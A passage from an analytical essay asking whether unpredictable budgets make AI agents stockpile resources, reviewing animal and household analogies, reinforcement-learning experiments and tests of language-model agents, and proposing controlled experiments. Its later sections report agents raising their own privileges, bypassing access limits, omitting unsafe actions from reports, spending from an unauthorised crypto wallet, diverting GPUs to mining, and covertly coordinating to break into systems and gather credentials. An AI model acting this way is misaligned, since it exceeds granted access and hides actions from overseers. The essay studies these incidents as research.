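A firm's managers might also hold cash for their own benefit, to avoid having to justify their spending to investors. Bates, Kahle and Stulz found no evidence that this explained the increase in firms' cash holdings. An AI agent that handles someone else's money could likewise hold a reserve that benefits its own task more than it benefits its principal.

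### How far the analogy goes

Birds store fat because their ancestors repeatedly faced hunger, and those that stored too little died. Households learn from lean years and from other people's misfortunes, and firms that run out of cash can go bankrupt. An AI agent has no such history unless its training supplies one. If its objective rewards every credit equally and it can keep running with an empty account, it has no reason to save against shortages as birds do.

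The comparison is more useful if the agent does have a starling's problem, either because it must stop when its credits run out or because its developers trained it through thousands of simulated shortages. The birds and plants show that selection can produce organisms that keep a suitable reserve without calculating anything. But Bateson and Pepper warn that evolved mechanisms can work badly in environments unlike the one that shaped them, for instance by storing too much fat where food is rich in energy. Similarly, an agent trained under irregular budgets might keep saving even when its budget is secure or it has the schedule of every future payment.

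The size of the starlings' response doesn't show how large an agent's would be. A starling that gains much more than 3 per cent in weight becomes easier prey, whereas an agent may lose almost nothing by holding a million credits instead of a thousand. But an agent may also have less reason to stockpile, because it can often ask its operator for more.

A problem similar to job choice can arise when comparing deployments of AI agents. If operators give their most cautious agents the most stable budgets, the comparison could hide a real effect of budget instability on stockpiling. Operators could avoid this by assigning budgets to identical agents at random.

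The evidence also covers only some kinds of stockpiling. The birds mostly built their reserves by eating, hiding food or using less energy, and the households built theirs by spending less of their own income. These studies support the prediction that some savers hold more resources, or more flexible ones, when supplies are unreliable. They did not test whether unreliable supplies make a saver more likely to take resources from others.

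## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who train artificial agents can vary how predictable a supply is while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible in studies of birds, households and firms. A direct test would give identical agents budgets that differ only in predictability, measure how much of a general-purpose resource they hold, and compare that amount with the calculated best reserve. None of the following experiments does all of this, but one on inventory comes close.

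### Stocking up for uncertain demand

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) describes an agent that manages stock for 40,000 simulated products. Each period, the agent observes its current stock, the product's price and costs, and demand in the last 32 periods, then decides how many units to buy. It faces need risk because it loses the sale and pays a penalty when it runs short. Holding extra stock also costs it money, because it pays a charge for unsold units.

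The researchers chose each product's average demand and its relative variability independently, so products with the same average could differ widely in how predictable they were. In the simplest version of the task, the best policy is to buy up to a fixed level S, which satisfies

P(demand ≤ S) = u/(u + o)

Here u is the loss from being one unit short, and o is the loss from holding one unit too many. The table gives the best level for an average demand of 100, using gamma distributions as the researchers did.

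| Standard deviation of demand | Best stock if u is nine times o | Best stock if u equals o |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 113 | 100 |
| 50 | 167 | 92 |
| 100 | 230 | 69 |

The same rise in unpredictability doubles the best stock in one column and cuts it by almost a third in the other. When demand is very variable, a few periods of huge demand pull up the average, and demand in most periods falls below it. Stocking up for the few huge ones is worthwhile only if shortages are much worse than surpluses.

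The agent learned stock levels close to optimal without being told what form the best policy took. Its average reward was within 0.5 per cent of what a policy that knew every product's demand distribution would earn. The researchers do not separately report how variability affected stock levels, but an agent that follows the optimum this closely should hold more of an unpredictable product when shortages are expensive. The trained agent's levels were further from optimal for the most variable products, whose demand is harder to estimate from 32 observations.

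This is good evidence that training can produce a sensible response to need risk. The evidence is only about the size of the reserve, because each product has a single use and no other buyer wants the stock.

Learned inventory policies don't always do so well. Kosasih and Brintrup (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Provides a Flexible Approach for Realistic Supply Chain Safety Stock*, tested three learning methods on a chain of a retailer, a warehouse and a factory, and all three did slightly worse than the mathematical solution. Designers may also build a reserve into the policy, in which case the agent's reserve reveals little about what learning would produce by itself. For example, *DeepStock* (2026) describes a system that replenishes all the products in Alibaba's business-to-consumer sales. Its designers wrote the idea of a base stock, a level to buy up to, into the policy the agent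 learns.

### Learning to save

Shi (2021), in *Learning from zero*, trained agents to divide their output between consumption and investment. The agents started with no knowledge of their preferences or the economy. The best policy is to invest a fixed share of output, 0.4 × 0.99 = 39.6 per cent, however much output varies. This policy includes no precautionary saving, so any departure from 39.6 per cent must come from the learning process.

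Shi compared three agents that differed only in exploration, the amount of random variation they added to their choices. When Shi changed the economy so that good and bad periods tended to last, the best split between consuming and investing stayed the same. But the agent that explored least consumed almost everything it had, and the agent that explored most invested nearly everything. The agent in between did best. Someone who saw only the most exploratory agent might have concluded that a changing environment makes agents hoard.

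*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2025) simulates fifty households whose best level of saving depends on risk. They earn 1 unit per quarter when employed and 0.47 when unemployed, and can't borrow. Each quarter, an employed household has a 6 per cent chance of losing its job and an unemployed one has a 39 per cent chance of finding work. Every household starts with a neural network that estimates the value of savings almost perfectly, and adjusts the network each quarter based on its own experience.

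All the households faced the same odds, but some were unluckier than others. Among households with equal assets and income, those with more past unemployment consumed less. The effect was small: Kaplowitz estimates that a household that had always been unemployed would consume about 0.04 units a quarter less than one that had never been unemployed. The corresponding estimate for real American households is roughly ten times as large, though it comes from data at two-year intervals.

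These households never estimate the probability of unemployment. When a household loses its job, the future looks worse than its network predicted, so the network lowers the value it assigns to savings levels near the household's current one, and lowers it less at higher levels. This makes the value curve steeper, so an extra unit of savings seems more worthwhile.

Bad luck raised saving, but learning as a whole reduced it, because the households consumed more on average than fully informed ones would have. In a separate comparison, Kaplowitz gave one household four quarters of employment and another four quarters of unemployment. Afterwards, the lucky household's policy was to consume more than the optimum at every level of assets, while the unlucky household's was to consume less than the optimum if poor but more if rich.

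*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reconciles the two studies by noting that Shi's agent approaches the optimal rule in the long run, while Kaplowitz describes behavior before learning converges. An agent whose environment keeps changing may spend much of its life in that earlier phase, so its reserve could depend as much on recent luck as on the risk it faces.

### Making the environment steadier

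Agents can also respond to an unpredictable environment by bringing it under control. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise. Each agent keeps a running estimate, p, of how likely different states are, based on what it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward for reaching state s is

r = log p(s)

so familiar states earn more than surprising ones. In Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player acts, the agents learned to clear rows and eventually played without losing, though nobody rewarded them for the score. In a maze with enemies, agents with an added bonus for exploration learned to look for the doors to a safe room. The search exposed them to more surprise at first, in return for much less later.

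These agents gave something up early to make their future more stable, without storing anything. But they were rewarded directly for predictability, whereas an agent with an ordinary task would stabilize its surroundings only as far as instability interfered with the task. Berseth and colleagues also found that adding the surprise penalty to an ordinary reward helped agents learn more quickly to survive and walk. Designers could therefore have a practical reason to penalize surprise, which might make agents more inclined to control the source of their uncertainty.

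Some researchers train agents to maximise *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different states, empowerment is 2 bits. If one action in five instead leads to one of the four states at random, empowerment falls to 1.15 bits. An agent with this objective would have a reason to acquire whatever makes its actions reliable. At the extreme, *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) points out that an agent whose actions have no effect on what follows has no need to plan. Such an agent would also have no use for a reserve of resources.

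### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) shows that agents can keep stockpiling a resource after it stops being useful. The agents moved through mazes containing keys and chests. They earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up one key, but none for collecting keys. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers put the agents in mazes with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

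Fetching a useless key fits the definition of stockpiling because it takes time that the agent could spend opening chests. But the keys were scarce in training, not unpredictable, and their only use is to open chests. The experiment shows that scarcity in training can create a lasting habit, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty would do the same.

Turner describes a more worrying version, in which an agent trained on many tasks learns to seek resources for their own sake, because gaining them improved its performance in training. Such an agent would seek resources whether or not its current environment was risky.

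Training on a wider range of situations might prevent the habit. In one of the inventory tasks, the agent could return unwanted stock. The researchers started its training runs with random amounts of stock, because an agent that always started with none would rarely have too much and so would never learn when to return it. Langosco's agents similarly had little practice with surplus keys.

### Volatility in training and in deployment

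An agent's policy reflects the environments it trained in, and volatility in deployment affects its behaviour only if the agent can detect it and respond. For example, the log-utility agent from the theory of saving did best on Monday by saving 3 credits if Tuesday's allowance was certain to be 4, and 4 credits if the allowance was equally likely to be 0 or 8. If training finds the best policy for the certain allowance and the policy then stays fixed, the agent will still save 3 credits when it is deployed with the uncertain one.

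| Training environment | Saved in a calm deployment | Saved in a volatile deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 | 3 |
| Volatile | 4 | 4 |
| Half calm, half volatile, and the agent can't tell which | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Half calm, half volatile, and the agent can tell which | 3 | 4 |

Only the last agent saves more because its deployment is volatile. Stabilizing the second agent's budget would not change how much it saves. Someone who tested the first agent in a volatile deployment might wrongly conclude that volatility never leads to stockpiling, when the agent had simply never learned to deal with it.

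The inventory agent is like the one in the last row. It trained on products with very different demand patterns, and recent demand is one of its inputs, so a single fixed policy can set different stock levels for products with steady and erratic demand. It did better when the researchers gave it data from 64 past periods instead of 32, and worse when they gave it only 16. This makes statistical sense because, if demand is roughly normal, an estimate of its standard deviation is typically off by about 18 per cent with 16 observations, 13 per cent with 32 and 9 per cent with 64. Rare shocks are much harder to detect, since a shock with a 1 per cent chance of occurring each period will be missing from a 32-period record 72 per cent of the time.

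The agents in Shi's and Kaplowitz's models instead keep adjusting their policies. They can cope with changes that their earlier experience didn't cover, but they may also mistake a run of bad luck for a change in the environment.

### How training can change the size of a reserve

Even in a stable environment, training details such as the discount factor γ can lead an agent to hold more or fewer resources than it should. Designers often choose γ to make training work well rather than to reflect how long the agent will run. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) studied agents in a small maze. Agents that could see their exact position did well with γ = 0.99. Agents with no memory that could sense only the walls to their east and west did better with γ = 0.4 and more exploration. If designers lower γ for this reason in an agent that manages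 a budget, it will also keep a smaller reserve. Barfuss and Mann also simulated the harvesting of a renewable resource, but they measured learning speed and reward, not how much of the resource the agents left in stock.

The length of a training episode matters because anything the agent still holds at the end is worthless unless the designer gives it a value. The inventory researchers ended each training run after 100 periods and credited the agent with the purchase price of its remaining stock. Otherwise, the agent could have learned to run down its stock towards the end. *tinyMAN* (2022), which describes an energy manager for wearable devices, penalizes the agent for finishing with too little battery charge. Without such a credit or penalty, an agent trained in short episodes may save too little in a long deployment, but setting it too high will teach the agent to hoard.

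Training may also contain too few rare shocks. If a shock hits one episode in 1,000 and the agent trains for 1,000 episodes, it has a 37 per cent chance of never meeting the shock, and would then learn to keep no reserve for it. Developers can add extra shocks to the training data, but an agent that trains on too many will overestimate how often they occur and stockpile too much.

Exploration tends to use resources up. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to drive a car up a mountain and unload its goods at the top. Standard algorithms tried unloading at random and ran out of goods while the car was still low on the slope, so they had trouble learning to deliver at the top. The researchers improved matters by multiplying the agent's bonus for exploring new states by

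(resources left + α)/(starting resources + α)

where α is a positive constant that sets how strongly the remaining resources affect the bonus. In some tasks the agents then needed only about a tenth as much experience to learn. Resource use in these tasks was entirely predictable, so the experiment says nothing about uncertainty. It does show that designers may have good reasons to reward agents for conserving resources during training. The bonus shrinks as states become familiar, but a habit of conserving might remain, as it did with the keys.

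Exploration can also make an agent more cautious. Some algorithms evaluate a policy with the agent's random exploratory actions included. If those actions occasionally waste a credit, a policy that keeps a spare credit will score better. The agent may continue to keep the spare credit after its designers turn off the random actions.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment needs an environment in which each form of stockpiling can occur without the others. Suppose an agent manages a daily budget and does two kinds of task. It can hold general credits or cheaper tools that work for only one kind of task. It shares a pool of credits with several other agents whose behaviour is fixed. It can save from its own share, pay for a steadier allowance, or claim more than its share of the pool.

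The experimenter would introduce one kind of uncertainty at a time and pair it with a predictable control that has the same average effect. Tests of supply risk should also include a control in which the allowance rises and falls on a known schedule, to separate volatility from unpredictability. Lean spells should last equally long in the scheduled and unpredictable environments. *Energy Harvesting Wireless Communications* (2015) notes that devices that gather their own energy need larger batteries when low-energy periods last longer, so longer lean spells could raise reserves regardless of how predictable they are.

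The experimenter should test each pair with linear, quadratic and logarithmic rewards, and with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. The quadratic reward is the most informative because if a quadratic agent with easy access to loans saves more under supply risk, the extra saving can't come from prudence. The experimenter could then add a borrowing limit, or end the run when the credits are gone, to see how much each change adds to saving.

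Agents must also pay to hold credits, for example 1 per cent of the balance each day, so that an idle balance doesn't count as stockpiling.

| Outcome | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Credits held beyond the day's needs | The best reserve, calculated from the known odds |
| Flexibility | The share of holdings in general credits | The share in the predictable control |
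| Denial to others | Other agents' requests that the pool can't meet | The same pool when the agent can't save or claim extra |

Existing simulations could be a starting point for experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Investment and Saving Strategy Selection* (2022) describes nearly 30,000 simulated savers who face unemployment and divide their income between consumption, assets they can sell quickly and assets they can't. This setup would suit a test of flexibility. *DSDF* (2021) includes a foraging world where six agents can store food or leave it for others, and three of them act partly at random. With some changes, this world could be used to test how control noise affects what agents leave for one another.

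With six kinds of uncertainty, two versions of each, three reward curves and two discount factors, the experiment has 72 conditions. Results differ between training runs, so each condition needs several. If reserves typically vary by 1 credit from run to run, the experimenter needs about 21 runs per condition for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1-credit effect, or roughly 1,500 runs in all. That is feasible in a small simulated world. *DeepStock* warns that results in this field depend heavily on the settings of the learning algorithm, so the experimenter should tune the agents equally carefully in every condition. Otherwise, agents in the noisy environment might hold different reserves only because they had learned less well.

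The experimenter should also train some agents in calm conditions, some in volatile ones and some in both, and test every agent in both conditions. If saving depends mainly on the training environment, deploying agents in calmer conditions will do little to reduce it, and developers will have to change the training.

If the logarithmic agents held larger reserves when budgets were unpredictable and the quadratic agents did not change theirs, the agents would have learned to save roughly as the theory of saving predicts. Designers could then limit stockpiling by changing the shape of the reward. The worry about power-seeking would gain support if agents with unpredictable budgets claimed more credits from the shared pool than agents with steady budgets of the same average size, even though the agents with unpredictable budgets could have saved from their own share or paid for a steadier allowance.

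## Tests and deployments of language-model agents

A language-model agent may keep a reserve because, before any reinforcement learning, its model learned to predict human writing, which includes a lot of advice about saving for emergencies. The agents in the mazes and simulated warehouses had no such training. Researchers have tested language models in simulated worlds, in simulated businesses and on computers with deliberate faults. Most of these tests changed how scarce a resource was or whether a tool worked at all, so they don't show what happens when a resource becomes less predictable but no scarcer on average.

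### Scarcity in simulated worlds

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a grid world similar to Sugarscape, a classic simulation of foragers competing for food. Each agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and died when its energy ran out. The prompt described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

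In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50 per cent, and the other five models never did. When the researchers added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's didn't change.

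Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's drop suggests that its original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that its choices depend heavily on wording. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. With so few, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear about 8 per cent of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

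Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring a reserve. GPT-4o-mini agents lived in a world with plenty of food and could reproduce by using 150 units of energy. Most did so soon after they had enough, but a substantial minority first built up much more. Since the agents had no goal, we can't tell whether they gave anything up by waiting. Food was also plentiful throughout, so the larger reserves can't have been a response to a change in risk.

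Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents harvest a shared renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve it. The study left sudden shocks to the resource, and changes in how fast it regrows, for future work. The energy-sharing experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test such changes either.

### Cash in simulated businesses

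Simulated businesses look more promising, because an agent has to buy stock before it knows what customers will want. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a vending machine, ordering products from suppliers and restocking it. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, and in a competitive version several agents each run their own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists half a dozen similar tests, covering online shops and a supermarket, and notes that agents in these tests are scored mainly on their accumulated economic outcomes.

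A large cash balance is hard to interpret when money is the score, because an agent can build one by succeeding at its task, without giving up anything to be safe. A large balance can also come from incompetence. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model mistakenly believed that its orders had already arrived. It couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and eventually tried to close the business. An agent in that position may have unspent cash because it has stopped trading.

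Researchers could still use these simulations to study reserves if they recorded cash and stock daily and added the controls from the decisive experiment proposed for reinforcement-learning agents.

Li, Kim and Chen (2026), at Dartmouth, use a set-up that is closer to the theory of saving. In *Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction*, language-model agents manage a home battery with random electricity prices and occasional blackouts, and the researchers compare the agents' decisions with a calculated optimum. The battery is a real reserve because the agent gives up the chance to sell the power it keeps. But blackouts also make supply scarcer, so testing the effect of unpredictability would require a control with scheduled blackouts.

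### When tools stop working

The most thorough test of agents in unreliable conditions is *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether agents go beyond their task. The researchers gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and planted harmless errors on the computers the agents used, such as a missing file or a website error for too many requests. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in five agent systems, the software that connects a model to its tools.

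The agent took an action that the researchers classed as unsafe or harmful, with at least medium severity, in 1,297 (65 per cent) of 2,000 runs with errors. Examples include searching private files, emailing strangers and weakening security settings. The researchers found only one such action in 406 successful runs of the same kinds of task without errors. Agents left about half of the unsafe behaviour out of their final reports.

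Some of this behaviour gave agents more access than they had been granted. In 144 runs where GPT-5 agents met one of two kinds of permission error, the researchers recorded 66 cases of an agent raising its own privileges. In 72 runs where a website limited the number of requests, they recorded 44 cases of an agent bypassing an access restriction. A request limit rations a resource, so these agents took more of it than the website allowed.

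The agents mostly used the extra access straight away rather than building a reserve. In one run that came closer to stockpiling, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 found a way round a network block and saved the instructions in a memory that later agents would read. Its final report mentioned the workaround, but not that it had saved the instructions.

Jha and colleagues provide good evidence that obstacles lead agents to overreach, but an obstacle differs from an unpredictable environment. Many of the jobs were impossible as stated, so the agents faced worse prospects as well as a surprise. A fairer test would compare a page that fails at random half the time with one that always fails on the first request and works on the second. Both take two requests on average, but only the first is unpredictable. The researchers' software can already produce errors with a chosen probability, so this would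 be a small change.

### Three explanations of caution

If a language-model agent keeps more credits when its allowance becomes unreliable, it may have calculated from the stated odds that a reserve is worthwhile. Or it may be imitating human advice to keep one, or continuing a habit of holding spare resources that reinforcement learning rewarded. These explanations call for different remedies. A steadier allowance should reduce a calculated reserve, but it might not change a habit.

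The best evidence for imitation comes from financial advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected 952 American adults' requests for advice and submitted them to GPT-5.2. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed the model's advice every year from the age of 22. The model discussed emergency funds or other readily available money in 84 per cent of its answers, although only 6 per cent of the adults had mentioned the subject.

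The model recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income when requests mentioned the state of the economy, usually with worries about inflation or recession. The researchers had matched requests at random to simulated people of similar age, income and employment, so the difference came from the content of the requests. The model could have been imitating text in which talk of a recession often comes with advice to save. It could also have been calculating how much to save, since someone who expects a recession has reason to expect a lower and less certain income.

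After a job loss that cut income by about half, the model recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even for people with ample savings. In the optimum the researchers calculated, spending barely fell because people drew on their savings. The result was similar when the request listed all of a person's savings, so missing information doesn't explain it. Building a reserve and then not using it in an emergency looks more like following a remembered rule than taking a calculated precaution. The recommended saving rates were also often round numbers, and 31 per cent of them were multiples of 10 per cent.

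Choukhmane and colleagues needed a discount factor of 1.034 to match the language model's advice with a standard model of saving. That value means weighting next year's spending slightly more than this year's. When they replaced the adults' requests with a detailed prompt that referred to life-cycle planning, the discount factor fell to 0.99 and the language model recommended using savings more sensibly after a shock. A buffer stock depends heavily on patience, so the way an operator words an agent's instructions could affect its reserve more than an unreliable budget does.

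GPT-5.2 was advising people here, and might treat a computing budget of its own differently. The researchers set it to low reasoning to resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT. With more reasoning it might have calculated more, as in the small coin-game test, where reasoning models changed their choices when told to answer quickly.

Other studies suggest that models don't choose from fixed preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models' economic choices change with how the options are presented. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) finds that GPT-4o and o1-mini chose more cautiously than human participants, and that their answers differed more from the human data in Chinese than in English. However, cautious choices between gambles are evidence of risk aversion, which is different from prudence.

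The most relevant evidence on habits learned through reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. Some received rewards after using these unintended methods, so unreliable training conditions may have taught them to look for extra access. Nobody has yet shown that training gives language models a similar habit of saving resources for later.

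### Telling the explanations apart

Three changes to an experiment would help to separate these explanations.

| Change | Calculation | Imitation of advice | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds, different wording | Same reserve | Larger when the wording mentions emergencies or recessions | May change if the task looks less like those in training |
| No written reasoning | Further from the best reserve | Little change | Little change |
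| Costs that make saving a mistake | No reserve | Still keeps a reserve | Still keeps a reserve, unless training included similar costs |

In *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, Hao and Xie (2025) gave five language models two-period spending problems. The models either received an explicit utility function or had to rely on intuition. A model that saves sensibly only when given the function can calculate from a formula, but may decide some other way without one.

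We can adapt the earlier example, in which the agent has 10 credits on Monday and receives an allowance of either 0 or 8 on Tuesday, to test whether an agent saves when saving is a mistake. Suppose every credit produces 1 unit of value on either day, and a tenth of saved credits expire overnight. Saving 4 credits then loses 0.4 units, however uncertain the allowance is. An agent that calculates correctly will save nothing, but one that follows the usual advice to save for emergencies will still save some.

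A stricter test uses 400c − c³/3, a utility function from the theory of saving that calls for a smaller reserve when supply is risky. People almost never advise saving less because income has become riskier, so a model that cut its reserve would probably have worked out the answer rather than repeated common advice.

The test without written reasoning is the weakest of the three, because a model may do some calculation without writing it down. Imitation and habit are hard to separate by changing the task alone. Researchers could instead give the same problems to a model before and after its reinforcement learning. That training may also make the model better at calculating, so the most useful problems are those where saving is a mistake. If the model saves more on those problems after training, better calculation can't be the reason.

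### Agents that took more than their task required

Reports from AI companies show that agents sometimes acquire money, computing power or access without permission. Tom's Hardware describes an experimental agent that diverted graphics processors from their intended use to mining cryptocurrency, though it hadn't been told to do this and its task didn't require it. This is one of the clearest cases of an agent seeking a general-purpose resource, but nothing in the account suggests that an uncertain supply played a part.

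In another case, a model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers hadn't given it. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model had been left without funds for a coding task. It was therefore responding to a shortage, and it spent the money instead of keeping it. In written reasoning quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the model questioned whether it had permission, then justified the spending by noting that the "funds could be stolen anytime" and treating them as effectively abandoned.

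The largest case began during OpenAI's training runs in May 2026 and reached other companies in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another. During security tests, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were looking for answers to their assigned tasks, but some stopped working on their tasks and began collecting information, credentials and other access that might be useful to the group. Others saw what was happening and refused to take part.

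Collecting access for no particular task, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, is closer to stockpiling than anything in the controlled tests. OpenAI identifies causes other than an unpredictable supply, including rewards for cheating during training, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Broken tools in training may have contributed through the habit described above, but a broken tool is an obstacle whether or not the agent could have predicted the failure.

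### Why incident reports can't give a rate or a cause

Calculating how often agents overreach requires the number of runs in which they could have done so, as well as the number in which they did. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, but 19 in a million runs would be a rate a thousand times higher than 19 in a billion. OpenAI may also have missed some cases, since Forlini reports that it discovered three of the four newest only months after they happened.

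*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, contains 44 cases. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where its staff picked the most interesting examples from a much larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on testing new models. Thirteen of those concern Mythos Preview and one concerns Opus 4.6. The difference could mean that Mythos Preview misbehaved more, that people used it more, or that Anthropic described its behaviour in more detail. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

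Finding the cause of incidents requires a comparison with runs in which nothing went wrong, because incident reports alone don't show how common a suspected cause is in other runs. Suppose 12 out of 20 incidents involved a broken tool. If tools break in 60 per cent of all runs, broken tools are no more common in the incidents than elsewhere. If tools break in 6 per cent of all runs, an agent with a broken tool is about 23 times as likely to cause an incident as one with working tools.

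OpenAI's account of the July incident does include one such comparison. The main security test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This is strong evidence that very hard tasks were connected with the misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused it, because agents probably spent longer on the unsolved tasks and so had more time to find the message board.

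OpenAI is now training agents to recognise when a task is broken or impossible, and to ask for clarification or stop. Testing agents on the same impossible tasks before and after this training would give better causal evidence than the incident reports.
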